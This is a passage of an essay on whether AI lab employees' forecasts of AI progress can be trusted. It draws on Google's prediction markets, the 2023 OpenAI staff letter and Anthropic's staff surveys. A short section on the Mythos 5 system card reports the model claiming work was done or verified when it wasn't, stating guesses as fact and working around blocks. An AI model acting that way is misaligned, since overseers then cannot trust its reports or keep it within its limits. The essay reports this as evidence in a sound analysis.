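Silence can distort the record. Suppose 60 of 100 former employees think their lab is on schedule and 40 think it has stalled. If half of the second group keep quiet, an outsider hears from 60 people in the first group and 20 in the second, so support for the schedule appears to be 75% instead of 60%. But the restrictions don't always make timelines look too short. They can also silence people who think a lab is moving dangerously fast, a view that several signers of the 2024 letter held.

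### Leaders' dates

In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House that it expected AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most fields to arrive in late 2026 or early 2027. The same month, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said AGI was five to ten years away. In its September 2026 post, OpenAI gave a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher.

The companies' dates differ, partly because they refer to different things. An automated AI researcher could exist years before AI that can do everything people can. As of December 2026, the period Anthropic predicted has begun and ends in a few months, so its forecast will be the first of the three to be tested, if people can agree whether a given model meets the description.

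If employees take their views from their leaders, Anthropic's staff should give earlier dates for AGI than Google DeepMind's. Hiring would produce the same pattern. Bénabou cites a model by the economist Eric Van den Steen in which managers with a strong vision attract employees who already share it. Someone who expects AGI in 2027 may well prefer a company whose chief executive agrees. The labs' AI models also differ, so their employees may have seen different evidence.

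A change in a leader's forecast would be more informative. Suppose a chief executive moved a forecast from 2027 to 2030 without any new model or test result having appeared. If the company's staff then moved their forecasts by a similar amount and employees of rival labs did not, the staff were probably following their leader.

Leaders also follow their staff. Sun pointed out that labs compete for a small number of researchers, and that an executive who doesn't care much about AI safety might pretend to because the researchers care. An executive could adopt ambitious dates for the same reason. So when a chief executive and a thousand employees agree, it isn't obvious who persuaded whom.

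### Why different labs agree

Researchers move between rival labs. Dario Amodei was a senior research leader at OpenAI before he and several colleagues left to found Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever worked at Google before he co-founded OpenAI, and Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling very capable AI, moved to Anthropic in 2024. Sun described pay packages of $100 million for researchers whom labs poach from one another "and back again". Researchers who change labs bring opinions they formed with former colleagues, so forecasts from two companies may have the same origin.

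They also share a social life. Sun's interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, described an AI community in which many people live together, read the same books and go to the same parties. Sun agreed that this insularity explained much of the gap between the community and the public. She said that many AI researchers she knew in San Francisco looked forward to a universal basic income and endless leisure, and didn't realise that most Americans want to work and dislike the idea. If she is right, people at several companies are making the same error about public opinion, which polls can check. This error could also affect their timelines, because how quickly AI changes the economy depends partly on whether people accept it.

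Employees of different labs also read the same public charts, such as those from the research group METR that show AI models completing longer and longer tasks. These charts give them a good reason to agree, even without contact between the labs. But an outsider who has already taken the charts into account shouldn't change their opinion again on hearing that lab employees find them convincing.

Links like these are why the earlier example with three labs assumed some correlation between companies.

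### The OpenAI staff letter of November 2023

On Friday, 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying it could no longer trust him. By Monday, employees were signing a letter in which they threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated him. Around 500 had signed when the letter became public that morning, and more than 700 by the afternoon, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns*. By the end of the day, 747 of 770 employees (97%) had signed, as The Irish Times reported in *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

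*OpenAI Staff Threatens Exodus, Jeopardizing Company's Future* (Metz, Mickle and Isaac, 2023) reports that the letter was on an internal message board, so employees could read it before deciding whether to sign, and may have seen who already had. From Monday morning, they could also see the running total in the news, because the journalist Kara Swisher had posted that 505 people had signed. Several employees, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, wrote on X that "OpenAI is nothing without its people."

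Most of the signers had probably not seen the board's evidence against Altman. PYMNTS reported that they accused the board of failing to provide any. Their signatures are therefore very weak evidence about whether the board's complaints were justified.

Employees had a lot of money at stake. Investors led by Thrive Capital planned to buy their shares at the $86 billion valuation. Fortune (2023) reported that the offer was due to close at the beginning of December, that the investors had not yet wired the money, and that the deal was "as good as dead" without Altman. Microsoft had said it would hire everyone, but Wccftech later described this as a verbal agreement, and one employee doubted that Microsoft would pay for the shares people would lose.

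Some employees later gave less flattering accounts of the letter. Wccftech reported that some had felt pressured to sign and that, according to one employee, nobody wanted to work at Microsoft. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip*, which draws on reporting by Business Insider, quotes one person as saying that Altman "is not the best CEO" but that millions of dollars were at stake. A former employee still in touch with staff called the threat "sort of a bluff". These are second-hand remarks from a few anonymous people, so they show that such motives existed but not how common they were.

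Even the people at the top of the list had mixed views. Sutskever, a board member, had helped remove Altman, then said he deeply regretted it and signed. Murati had told board members she had doubts about Altman's leadership. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, both had begun to document his actions before the board acted. Altman returned as chief executive within days.

An outsider would expect the total of 747 signatures under several explanations. Employees loyal to Altman would sign to get him back, and those who cared only about their shares would sign to save the sale. Employees with no opinion might sign because hundreds of colleagues had. Those who disliked Altman might sign because he could soon be their boss again and the list of people who hadn't signed would be very short.

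The speed of signing doesn't show whether employees imitated each other either. If 505 people had signed by Monday morning, 265 had not, and 242 of those (91%) signed by the end of the day. That could be imitation, but some of them may have been asleep when the letter appeared. Joining a mass threat is also safer, and the threat is more likely to work, when more people have already joined, so someone who would never have signed first could reasonably sign later without having learned anything new about Altman.

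Other evidence could have distinguished these explanations. If shared financial interest was the main cause, new employees with few shares should have signed less often than people about to sell millions of dollars' worth. A secret vote would have removed the fear of being one of the few who didn't sign, and holding it before anyone saw the letter would also have prevented imitation. Without such evidence, outsiders know only that almost everyone at OpenAI was willing to support the same demand in public. Their private opinions of Altman could have differed widely.

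### Employees who speak against their interests

The pressures described so far don't make everyone agree. Sutskever and Altman reportedly disagreed about how fast to commercialise AI, and in May 2024 Sutskever, Leike and several others who worked on safety left OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who helped organise the June 2024 letter, was willing to give up shares that made up most of his wealth so that he could criticise the company.

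Some of the people who left OpenAI kept their short timelines. Kokotajlo accused the company of racing recklessly to build AGI first, which suggests he didn't think AGI was far away. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had reportedly fired for leaking, published 165 pages in June 2024 on how AI might advance from GPT-4 to superintelligence. A wish to please OpenAI's managers can't explain these forecasts, though both men may have formed their views before or during their time there. Aschenbrenner also soon had a new financial interest in being right, because he started an investment fund that bets on AI.

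Sun's conversations are further evidence that employees mean what they say. Off the record, the vast majority of the people she knew in the industry expected AI to displace large numbers of workers within a few years. When she asked researchers what they would tell an ordinary 17-year-old, most had no idea. Wishful thinking would more naturally lead them to believe that their work will hurt nobody, although a belief in mass job losses does suit shareholders in one way, since it implies that the company's product will be very valuable. Speaking off the record makes the researchers less likely to be posing for the public, but it doesn't make their opinions independent.

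An incentive to hold a belief makes a person's statement of it weaker evidence, but it isn't a reason to think the belief is false. Suppose an employee without shares would say "AI is close" 80% of the time if it were true and 30% of the time if it were false, and that owning shares raises these figures to 95% and 80%. An outsider who thought the claim 50% likely should move to 73% after hearing it from the employee without shares, but only to 54% after hearing it from the shareholder.

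If the shareholder instead says that AI is *not* close, the outsider's probability should fall to 20%, slightly lower than the 22% it should fall to if the other employee said the same. A lab employee who publicly gives a long timeline therefore deserves at least as much attention as a neutral expert with the same knowledge.

Sun checks company claims by putting the same questions to independent experts. On the risks of AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons, she found many people outside the companies who were as worried as those inside, and concluded that the warnings were probably not hype. The same approach works for timelines if the outside experts have examined the evidence themselves and aren't just repeating what friends at a lab told them.

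## What happens when employees forecast inside other companies

Few forecasts about transformative AI can be checked yet, so nobody knows how accurate lab employees are as a group. But employees of other companies have made thousands of forecasts about their own employers' products and deadlines, and researchers have compared them with the outcomes, in most detail at Google.

### How Google's prediction markets worked

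In April 2005, Google opened internal *prediction markets*, in which employees traded contracts that paid out if a stated event occurred. *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008) analysed 70,706 trades made up to September 2007 on 270 questions, such as how many users Gmail would have at the end of the quarter. Most questions had two to five possible answers. Each answer had its own contract, which paid one Gooble, a unit of play money, if the answer proved correct and nothing otherwise. A price of 0.46 Goobles therefore meant that traders collectively thought an answer was about 46% likely.

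Every quarter, traders received new Goobles and 25 to 30 new questions, designed to be settled by the end of the quarter. Google then exchanged their Goobles for a proportional number of raffle tickets. The prizes totaled $10,000 a quarter, or about $25 to $100 per active trader, so traders had a small incentive to bet on what they believed.

About a third of the questions were just for fun, such as how critics would rate a *Star Wars* film. The others were about Google's business, including demand for its products, project deadlines and relevant news from outside the company.

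Of the 6,425 employees who had accounts, 1,463 traded at least once. They were more likely than other staff to be programmers and to work in Mountain View or New York, and 12% of them subscribed to the company's poker email list, compared with 3% of all employees. One trader wrote a program that took part in about half of all trades.

### Optimism about their own work

Prices were reasonably close to the true probabilities, but traders overpriced outcomes that were good for Google by about 10 percentage points. On questions with two answers, the better answer for Google had an average price of 46% and paid out only 20% of the time. The bias depended on the subject:

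| Subject of the question | How much traders overpriced good outcomes |
|---|---|
| Performance, such as deadlines and product quality | 21 points |
| Company news, such as office openings | 18 points |
| Demand for Google's products | 4 points |
| Outside news that affected Google | −10 points |

The figure for demand is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Google's employees were therefore much too optimistic about things they and their colleagues controlled, and somewhat too pessimistic about the outside world.

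Google's share price more than tripled over the period, and most of the rise came in 2005, when the bias was largest. That makes it less likely, though still possible, that the bias came from a run of disappointments nobody could have foreseen.

Traders also overestimated the chance of middling outcomes. On questions with five answers, the middle one had an average price of 30% and paid out 18% of the time. The best and worst outcomes together had a price of 41% and paid out 51% of the time. If lab employees make the same mistake, very early and very late dates for transformative AI are both more likely than they forecast.

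New employees at Google were more optimistic than their colleagues. *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) suggests that many of them came straight from university and hadn't yet learned that the company's deadlines were goals, not forecasts. Google's official advice was to set targets that teams would meet only 65% of the time. OpenAI has a target of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and a new employee there could similarly mistake it for a prediction.

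People working on a project, and their friends, also tended to bet on good outcomes for it, although the estimate for the project's own staff was too imprecise to rule out chance. Some may have wanted to impress managers, and others may have overestimated their team. The people closest to a project therefore seem to have both evidence and optimism about it, which makes their forecasts harder for an outsider to rely on.

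The share price also affected employees' forecasts. After a day on which Google's shares rose 2% more than usual, traders overpriced good outcomes by an extra 4.4 points. Good news about Google's projects can't explain the overpricing, because it would also have made good outcomes more frequent, and the contracts would have been worth their higher price. The effect was gone a day later, and Cowgill and Zitzewitz attribute it to company-wide mood swings. Many lab employees own shares in their employer, so an outsider who collects their forecasts should record the date of each one.

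### Whose trades resembled whose

In each trade, the buyer presumably thought the answer was more likely than the seller did. Cowgill and colleagues checked whether people near the buyer already held more of the contract than people near the seller. They found that if a colleague ten feet away was betting on an answer, an employee was 12–20% more likely to take the same side of a trade.

This similarity in trading decreased with distance, and people on different floors of the same building traded no more alike than people in different cities. A five-foot wall between two desks made no difference. People who asked each other for professional advice also traded alike, but friends didn't, after the researchers accounted for where the friends sat.

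Neighbours could have traded alike because Google seated like-minded people together. Its American employees moved desks about once every 90 days, so Cowgill and colleagues could compare an employee's trades with those of current neighbours, neighbours from three months earlier, and people who would become neighbours three months later. If the similarity had existed before people sat together, future neighbours should already have traded alike.

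Employees' trades resembled those of their current officemates and of people who had sat near them three months before, but mostly not those of people who would sit near them later. The estimated effect of future neighbours was between a fifth and a third of the effect of past neighbours, and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Sitting together therefore seems to have made people's opinions more alike, and some of the effect lasted after they moved apart.

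The study doesn't show whether neighbours passed on good evidence or just opinions. Most of the questions were outside the traders' main jobs. Cowgill and colleagues think this could be why sitting close together mattered more than working relationships, since people may discuss a side topic only when it takes no effort. AI timelines are probably a side topic for many lab employees too.

This method can't detect an opinion that the whole company shares. If every employee becomes equally more confident, the price rises but nobody has a reason to trade. Company-wide errors appear in the optimism figures instead. Google's staff had both a company-wide bias and smaller clusters of people who thought alike. An outsider who can interview ten lab employees would probably do better to choose them from different buildings than from the same room, but this would reduce only the effect of the clusters.

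### Better than the company's own experts

Despite these errors, the markets did well against forecasts by the companies' experts. *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2015), the published version of the 2013 paper, compared the two at Google, Ford and an unnamed producer of basic materials. The markets' mean squared error was up to 25% lower.

The comparison at Ford is the most demanding, because the company had long employed experts to forecast its weekly vehicle sales. The market's mean squared error was 26% lower than the experts', so its typical miss was about 14% smaller. With only 78 forecasts, a difference of this size would arise by chance about one time in ten. When Cowgill and Zitzewitz combined the two forecasts statistically, the market received a weight of 0.67 and the experts 0.38, so the experts had information that the market price did not reflect.

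At Google, the experts were product managers who had divided the possible outcomes into equally likely ranges when the market opened. They may have put less effort into this than Ford's specialists put into their forecasts. The market's forecasts were 27% better than theirs on questions about demand, where employees had little or no optimistic bias. There is no comparison for Google's project deadlines, where the bias was largest. The unnamed company's markets were 8–9% better than its experts on economic statistics.

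A group can have correlated errors and a shared bias and still win such a contest. Suppose fifty employees forecast when their company will finish a project. Each has a typical random error of six weeks, these errors have a correlation of 0.4, and everyone is also two weeks too early. By the effective-number formula, they are equivalent to only 2.4 independent forecasters. The mean squared error of their average is

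2² + 6² × (0.4 + 0.6/50) = 4 + 14.8 = 18.8

so the average typically misses by 4.3 weeks. An expert with no bias who typically misses by five weeks has a mean squared error of 25. This expert is better than any single employee, who typically misses by 6.3 weeks, but the employees' average has a mean squared error 25% below the expert's. If their shared bias were more than about 3.2 weeks, the expert would win.

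The experts at Ford and Google were employees themselves, so the markets' success there doesn't show whether a company's staff know more than outsiders.

### How the biases shrank

Google's prediction markets overpriced good outcomes by 21 points in 2005, 3 in 2006 and 9 in 2007. Traders with good past results tended to bet against the optimists. Those with poor results were more likely to stop trading, and only about a third of traders returned from one quarter to the next. The markets therefore became more accurate partly because unsuccessful forecasters left.

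The unnamed company's markets showed almost no bias. The company invited 58 employees with relevant expertise, and 57 of them took part, making about 220 trades each over nearly five years. That practice could explain their lack of optimism, but so could the fact that they were forecasting events outside the company.

Ford got much worse results when it asked employees to predict which proposed car features would appeal to focus groups. Features with only lukewarm support among employees almost never reached the required level of interest, but their contracts traded at prices that implied a fair chance. The researchers had data for only the first 15 days, so the traders had little time to learn from their mistakes.

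### Do employees know more than investors?

The stock market can be used to compare what employees and outsiders know. If a company's share price already reflects everything investors know, employees' behaviour should predict later returns only if employees know something investors don't.

Many American companies let staff buy shares at a discount, usually 15%. Babenko and Sen (2016), in *Do Nonexecutive Employees Have Valuable Information?*, found that companies in the top quarter for such purchases outperformed those in the bottom quarter by 10% over the following year. Their earlier presentation, *Do non-executive employees have information?* (2010), used data on 411 companies and estimated the difference at about 9% a year after adjusting for common sources of risk. Purchases predicted returns in plans open to all employees but not in plans mainly for top managers, so ordinary staff seem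 to have had useful information.

Employees' stock purchases may partly reflect shared evidence rather than separate discoveries. Babenko and Sen mention surveys indicating that companies with employee stock purchase plans also hold regular meetings between staff and top management. Other studies found no sign of inside knowledge in how much company stock employees bought for their retirement accounts, and Enron's employees held on to the company stock in theirs. Babenko and Sen point out that retirement accounts differ from stock purchase plans in their purpose and in the size of the discount.

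Employees can also say in Glassdoor reviews whether they expect their employer's business to get better or worse over the next six months. *What Do Employees Know?* (Huang, Li and Markov, 2018) found that the average answer helped to predict a company's operating performance. The average was more informative when it came from a larger and more diverse group, as one would expect if people in different jobs have different private evidence. The paper also found that the answers predicted bad news more strongly than good news. *Asset Pricing in the Information Age* (Sheng, 2025) found that companies with more hopeful employees later earned abnormal returns of 8–11% a year.

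However, the stock market tended to do worse after employees across many companies became more optimistic at once. Symitsi and Stamolampros (2021), in *Employee Sentiment Index*, combined Glassdoor forecasts from employees of thousands of American companies into a monthly index. A rise of one standard deviation in the index predicted a market return 2.4 percentage points lower over the next nine months, compared with an average of 7.6%. Their data cover 73 months, or only about eight separate nine-month periods, so the exact figure is uncertain.

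These results suggest that employees' views are better for comparing companies than for judging a whole industry. If only one AI lab's staff become more confident, they may well have seen something new. A rise in confidence at every lab in the same month could reflect real progress that all of them have seen, or a shared mood.

### From quarterly questions to AI timelines

Lab employees sit near each other, work on projects they want to succeed and include many new hires, so they are likely to make the same errors as Google's traders. Forecasting when the lab's own model will gain some ability is like forecasting a project deadline, where Google's staff were most optimistic. That would make lab employees' timelines too short. Forecasts of when AI will transform the economy depend more on the outside world. Google's staff were slightly pessimistic about outside news, but Ford's staff overestimated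 how much the public would like their ideas, so it is less clear which way lab employees would err.

The improvement with experience is much less likely to carry over to AI lab employees. Google's traders learned every three months which of their bets had failed, and most of their bias had gone by 2006, after three rounds of results. An employee who makes two-year forecasts one after another would need six years to get three results, and by then the lab might have replaced much of its staff. People whose timelines turn out wrong can also keep giving them, whereas Google's unsuccessful traders tended to drop out.

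Timeline questions are also harder to score. Google opened another internal market in 2020, which collected more than 175,000 predictions from over 10,000 employees, according to Google Cloud. Any employee could write a question. *Mantic Monday*, a column in the newsletter *Astral Codex Ten*, reports that this usually went badly because most people write poor questions. "When will we have AGI?" would be among the worst, since two people could watch the same events and disagree about whether AGI had arrived.

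The evidence from share purchases and reviews covers roughly the next six to twelve months, and Sheng found that employees' expectations became less predictive over longer periods. This evidence is a reason to take lab employees' forecasts about the next model or two seriously, but it is little help in judging whether they can forecast as far ahead as 2035.

A lab could ask its staff the kind of question Google used, such as whether a model will complete a particular week-long task without help by the end of March. By asking several each quarter, the lab would soon learn whether its staff tended to predict events too early or too late, and by how much. Secrecy would be an obstacle, because Google kept some confidential projects out of its markets, along with the goals that mattered most to its share price, and at an AI lab questions about these might be the ones outsiders care about.

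Managers would also have to accept the forecasts. Google failed for six quarters to hire a senior executive for an important project, and traders had given the goal poor odds. A senior manager joked to the staff about their lack of "brown-nosing", changed the search, and filled the job that quarter. Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies whose senior managers shut down or restricted a market after it forecast problems with a project.

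## What surveys and reports of AI lab staff show

Google's prediction markets tested employees' forecasts every quarter. AI labs have published little comparable evidence, but Anthropic has asked small groups of staff what its newest models can do, or will be able to do within three months. It reports the results in its *system cards*, which describe how it tested each model. The answers are in effect very short-term forecasts from people who used the models before the public could.

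### Sixteen employees on Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's safety policy set a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. The company used to show that a model fell below this threshold by giving it research tasks that it failed. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, roughly reached the scores Anthropic had set for ruling this ability out. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, the company therefore relied mainly on impressions of how the model handled long, complex tasks and on a survey of 16 employees to decide whether it had crossed the threshold. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed the model could do the job, either now or with the tools it might soon have.

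The answers were not unanimous at first, according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to its tools and scaffolding (the software that lets a model work through long tasks). Five of the 16 first chose an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted each of them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection.

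One of the five never directly answered the question. METR's more accurate summary was that, after the follow-up, fifteen people put the chance below 50% and one didn't say. When METR (2026) published the review in May, it expected Anthropic to revise its report to match.

One of METR's more serious objections was that the lowest answer option was "under 50%". Sixteen employees would have ticked the same box whether they all thought the chance was 45% or all thought it was 1%. A coarse question can make people's views look more alike than they are, as with the yes-or-no answers in the cascade model.

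The wording may also have favoured low answers. The survey's title included the safety level at stake, and employees read in the first line that their answers were a main input for ruling that level in or out. A heading above the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought this could lead employees to understate what the model could do.

The individual follow-ups might have had the same effect, because people may feel more pressure in a conversation than on a form. METR saw only summaries of the conversations, found no sign of strong pressure, and rated this a minor issue. But contacting only the people with high answers can lower the result even if nobody feels pressured. Suppose eight of the 16 think the model will probably qualify, eight think it won't, and two on each side misread the question and tick the wrong box. The first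 count is still eight to eight. If the company then talks only to the eight who ticked "likely", the two who did so by mistake correct their answers, but the two who ticked "unlikely" by mistake don't, and the count becomes six to ten.

All of these influences would make the model look less capable. Employees who own shares have a reason to believe in rapid progress, but a high answer in this survey was inconvenient because Anthropic would have been committed to writing a detailed case about the risks of a model above the threshold. An outsider who assumed that lab staff always exaggerate would have adjusted the results in the wrong direction.

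Even so, the conclusion was probably right. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but it relied on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated a field. (Anthropic could veto the review but removed nothing.) This is weak evidence of how accurate the staff are in general, because all fifteen gave the same answer to one question with one outcome, so they could only be right or wrong together.

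### Eighteen employees on Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's April 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview described a survey of 18 people. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer. Four gave it a 50% chance of being able to do so after three months of work on its scaffolding. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the answers with the respondents, as had happened with Opus 4.6, but it didn't hold those discussions this time.

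The published count therefore rose from zero to five people in two months, but the first answers hardly changed. Five of 16 people (31%) gave a high answer about Opus 4.6, and five of 18 (28%) did so about Mythos Preview, a much more capable model. The rise seems to have come from dropping the follow-up conversations. A real change in opinion could easily be missed in samples this small, and employees may also expect more of a "replacement" as they get used to better models.

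The survey leaves the group's average forecast very uncertain. The average could be anywhere from 17% to 53% if we count the person who thought a replacement already existed as 100% and assume the 13 people who gave lower answers were between 0 and 50%.

Anthropic gave more detail about the survey when it released its next model, Claude Opus 4.7. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that respondents gave Mythos Preview almost even odds of completing ambiguous week-long tasks and thought it would probably manage well-defined ones. Most still didn't expect it to become a full replacement for an employee. The answers about particular tasks are more useful to an outsider than those about replacing an employee, because they are easier to check later.

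### What a fourfold uplift means

The fourfold productivity uplift also comes from the Mythos Preview card. Anthropic asked technical staff how much the model raised their productivity compared with having no AI help. The answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about fourfold. METR describes this survey as a poll of 130 people on Slack, a workplace chat program.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that Anthropic did not explain what it meant by uplift. The word could refer to any of these:

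- how much faster employees would have to do everything, including meetings, to make up for losing AI
- how many times larger the workforce would have to be to make up for losing AI
- how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI
- what share of the work AI does

If employees really worked four times as fast at everything, Redwood Research would have cut its median forecast for an AI that automates coding from four years away to about 1.3 years.

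But if the poll measured how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI, a fourfold uplift could add very little value. METR gives the example of someone who spends a tenth of the working week making a website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. In a 40-hour week, the four hours spent on the website would have taken 120 without AI, and the other 36 hours would be unchanged. The total would be 156 hours, so by this measure AI has made the person 3.9 times faster. If the website isn't worth much, the employer has gained almost nothing.

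Redwood Research roughly estimated that AI help was worth as much as having everyone work 1.55 times as fast, and believed that Anthropic employees who had thought about the question in some detail would give an answer closer to 1.5 than to 4. If its estimate is right, the poll's answer was too high by a factor of about 2.6. Independent mistakes are unlikely to explain so large an error. If each employee's answer were typically off by a factor of two, the geometric mean of 130 answers would typically be off by only 6%. A shared bias could explain it, for example if most of the staff compared last week's work with and without AI.

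Employees may have another error in common, even if they never discuss it. Someone who has just received a new model is likely to think of the tasks that used to fill the day and now take minutes. It takes longer to notice the tasks that the model didn't speed up, which now slow down the rest of the work.

Even if everyone agreed on the uplift, they could still disagree about timelines. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so AI progress speeds up by less than their work does. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take an uplift of about 40x, roughly ten times what it observed. Redwood Research estimated that it would take about 5.3x.

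In Redwood Research's model, the speed of research is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where labour is how fast the staff work. If staff work four times as fast with the same computing power, research goes 4^0.55, or about 2.14, times as fast. Research accounts for two thirds of AI progress and larger training runs for the rest, so total progress is

(2/3) × 2.14 + 1/3 = 1.76

times as fast. With Redwood Research's own figure of 1.55 for the staff, progress would be only 18% faster.

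The gap between 40 and 5.3 comes from different assumptions about how research works, not from different views of how much the model helped the staff. Seeing the model every day therefore gives employees less of an advantage over outsiders in forecasting this part of a timeline.

Leaders and staff can also appear to disagree more than they do. In February 2026, Dario Amodei told Dwarkesh Patel that coding models were giving a total speed-up of perhaps 15–20%. Employees Anthropic surveyed about Opus 4.6 that month estimated their own productivity gains at between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100%. Amodei seems to have meant overall progress, while the staff were describing their own work, so both could be right.

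### Discoveries that shrank

In the first weeks of internal use, several people claimed that Mythos Preview had independently made a major research contribution. Anthropic followed up on each claim and found that the contribution was real, but smaller than it first seemed or of a different kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach a person had specified, and in others the credit was harder to assign once the full timeline was clear.

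This is fairly direct evidence that insiders' first impressions of a new model can err in the same direction. But Anthropic acknowledged that focusing on positive claims introduced some selection bias. If fifty employees each misjudge a contribution by a random amount, most of those who announce a major discovery will have judged too high, so their claims will shrink when someone checks them. Employees who underrated the model's work would have made no claim to check. The follow-up to the Opus 4.6 survey had the same weakness, because Anthropic questioned only the high answers.

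An employee's account of a discovery therefore deserves more weight two months after a model arrives than in its first week. The employee's knowledge of the work also matters. Anthropic's most direct evidence that AI hadn't produced the gains in Mythos Preview came from interviews with the people who had worked on the relevant advances, and the company could not publish the details. A colleague on another project who agreed with them would add little without knowing those details.

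### What Anthropic relied on in June

Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 no longer used a staff survey to judge whether its strongest model could automate AI research. Anthropic instead relied mainly on employees' extensive use of Mythos 5 in their own work, and concluded that the model did not seem close to replacing the company's research scientists and engineers, especially senior ones.

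It supported this with failures from a sample of 886 everyday uses. In 41 of them, the model stated an unverified guess as fact. In 16, it reported work as done or verified when it wasn't. In nine, it worked around a block instead of stopping.

Such records can include failures that staff would leave out of a discussion. In the hidden-profile experiments, groups tended to overlook facts that only one member knew, and a failed task may be one of those facts. But Anthropic used Claude to find and sort the problems, and it published only selected examples, so outsiders can't count the problems again themselves.

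The company also compared the model's test scores with its past trend, and said that internal measures, most of them unpublished, showed much less than a doubling in the pace of progress. METR tested an early version on 38 of its hardest software tasks and thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. METR's agreement is stronger evidence than agreement from another Anthropic team because METR ran its own tests, although it too used some information from the company.

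The April judgement about Mythos Preview came from one person, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who talked to employees and observed their work. A judgement like that can draw on the experience of hundreds of people, but an outsider should count it as one forecast and not count it again when employees repeat it.

### A low estimate from METR's own staff

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 people in technical jobs. Academics and PhD students were the largest group, with 129 people, and the rest included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 48 people who had founded or managed something. METR asked separately how much faster AI made their work and how much more valuable. These results and the earlier ones refer to different people, models and definitions:

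| Who made the estimate | What they estimated | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff using Opus 4.6 | Their productivity | 2× (median) |
| Anthropic staff using Mythos Preview | Their productivity | About 4× (geometric mean) |
| METR's 349 respondents | Their speed | 3× (median) |
| METR's 349 respondents | The value of their work | 1.4–2× (medians of three questions) |
| Redwood Research | Anthropic staff's equivalent speed at everything, with Mythos Preview | About 1.55× |

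METR's own employees reported the smallest gains in value of any group it studied. METR offers four explanations. Its staff know its earlier finding that people overestimate how much AI helps them, so they may have given more accurate estimates. They may instead have given that finding too much weight. They may do different tasks, or they may be less able to switch to the tasks where AI would help most. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation.

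This resembles the problem of judging a lab's staff, except that METR's employees were less impressed by AI than other people, rather than more. They share a piece of evidence and an employer, and their answers differ from everyone else's. The evidence may have made them more accurate or given them a shared bias. We can't tell which from the survey, because nobody measured how much AI actually helped the respondents. A trial comparing METR employees' work with and without AI would help settle this.

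METR examined the seven respondents who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. It could see public work from two and was confident that both had overstated their gains. A third seemed to have AI agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR suspected that this had increased the quantity of output more than its value. The other four claims were doubtful or impossible to assess.

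The sample wasn't representative either. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, while a much higher share of its own staff and their contacts did.

### The same error without copying

METR's doubts about such estimates go back to an early 2025 trial with 16 experienced software developers. METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. Afterwards, the developers believed that AI had cut the time they needed by about 20%, but it had increased that time by 19%, so they overestimated the benefit by about 40 percentage points on average. They could err in the same direction without copying one another because each developer judged their own work.

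Respondents to METR's 2026 survey estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025. METR notes that this fits the time saving that the developers in the trial had perceived. However, METR also measured the effect of AI on those developers and found that their perception was badly wrong. The survey respondents had different jobs and may have been right about themselves, but their rough agreement with the developers is poor evidence that they were.

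The trial is a bad guide to how AI affects developers' speed now. METR ran another in late 2025, and its results leaned towards a speed-up. Many developers kept tasks out of the new trial because they didn't want to do them without AI, so METR thought its estimate was unreliable and probably too low. Models have improved a great deal since. People may still misjudge how much AI helps them, but nobody knows whether lab employees in late 2026 overestimate it by 40 points, overestimate it by five, or underestimate it.

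### Disagreement among AI industry staff

Surveys of productivity cover the present, but a 2026 study by the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and the Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts about AI from several groups, including 27 people who worked in the AI industry. The response rate was low, and forecasts varied more within groups than between them.

This suggests that knowing someone works in the AI industry doesn't help much in predicting their forecast, and it is some evidence that people in the industry don't all repeat the same view. As in the earlier examples, though, the spread of the answers doesn't show whether their errors are independent. If an event comes decades later than the industry staff and the other groups expect, nearly all of them will be wrong in the same direction despite their disagreements. Close agreement among the 27 wouldn't have shown that their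 errors were correlated either, since accurate forecasts also resemble each other.

A sample of the whole industry also contains few colleagues to compare. If the 27 people came in equal numbers from nine companies, only 27 of the 351 possible pairs would share an employer. The low response rate is another problem, because people who answer may have thought more about AI, or feel more strongly about it, than those who don't.

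Measuring the correlation of errors within a lab requires knowing what each person forecast, where that person worked and what happened. No public dataset appears to link all three for AI lab employees, so this correlation is unmeasured.

With such a dataset, a researcher could multiply the errors of each pair of colleagues on each question, average the products over all pairs and questions, and divide by the average squared error. Repeating this for pairs from different labs would show how much more alike colleagues' errors are.

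The number of questions would matter more than the number of employees, because each question provides only one example of the error everyone shares. With *Q* independent questions, normally distributed errors and a very large staff, an estimate of the shared variance is typically off by a fraction √(2/*Q*), which is 50% after eight questions and 20% after 50. A survey that asks a thousand employees for one date cannot measure the correlation, even after the date has passed.

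### More than two dozen sources

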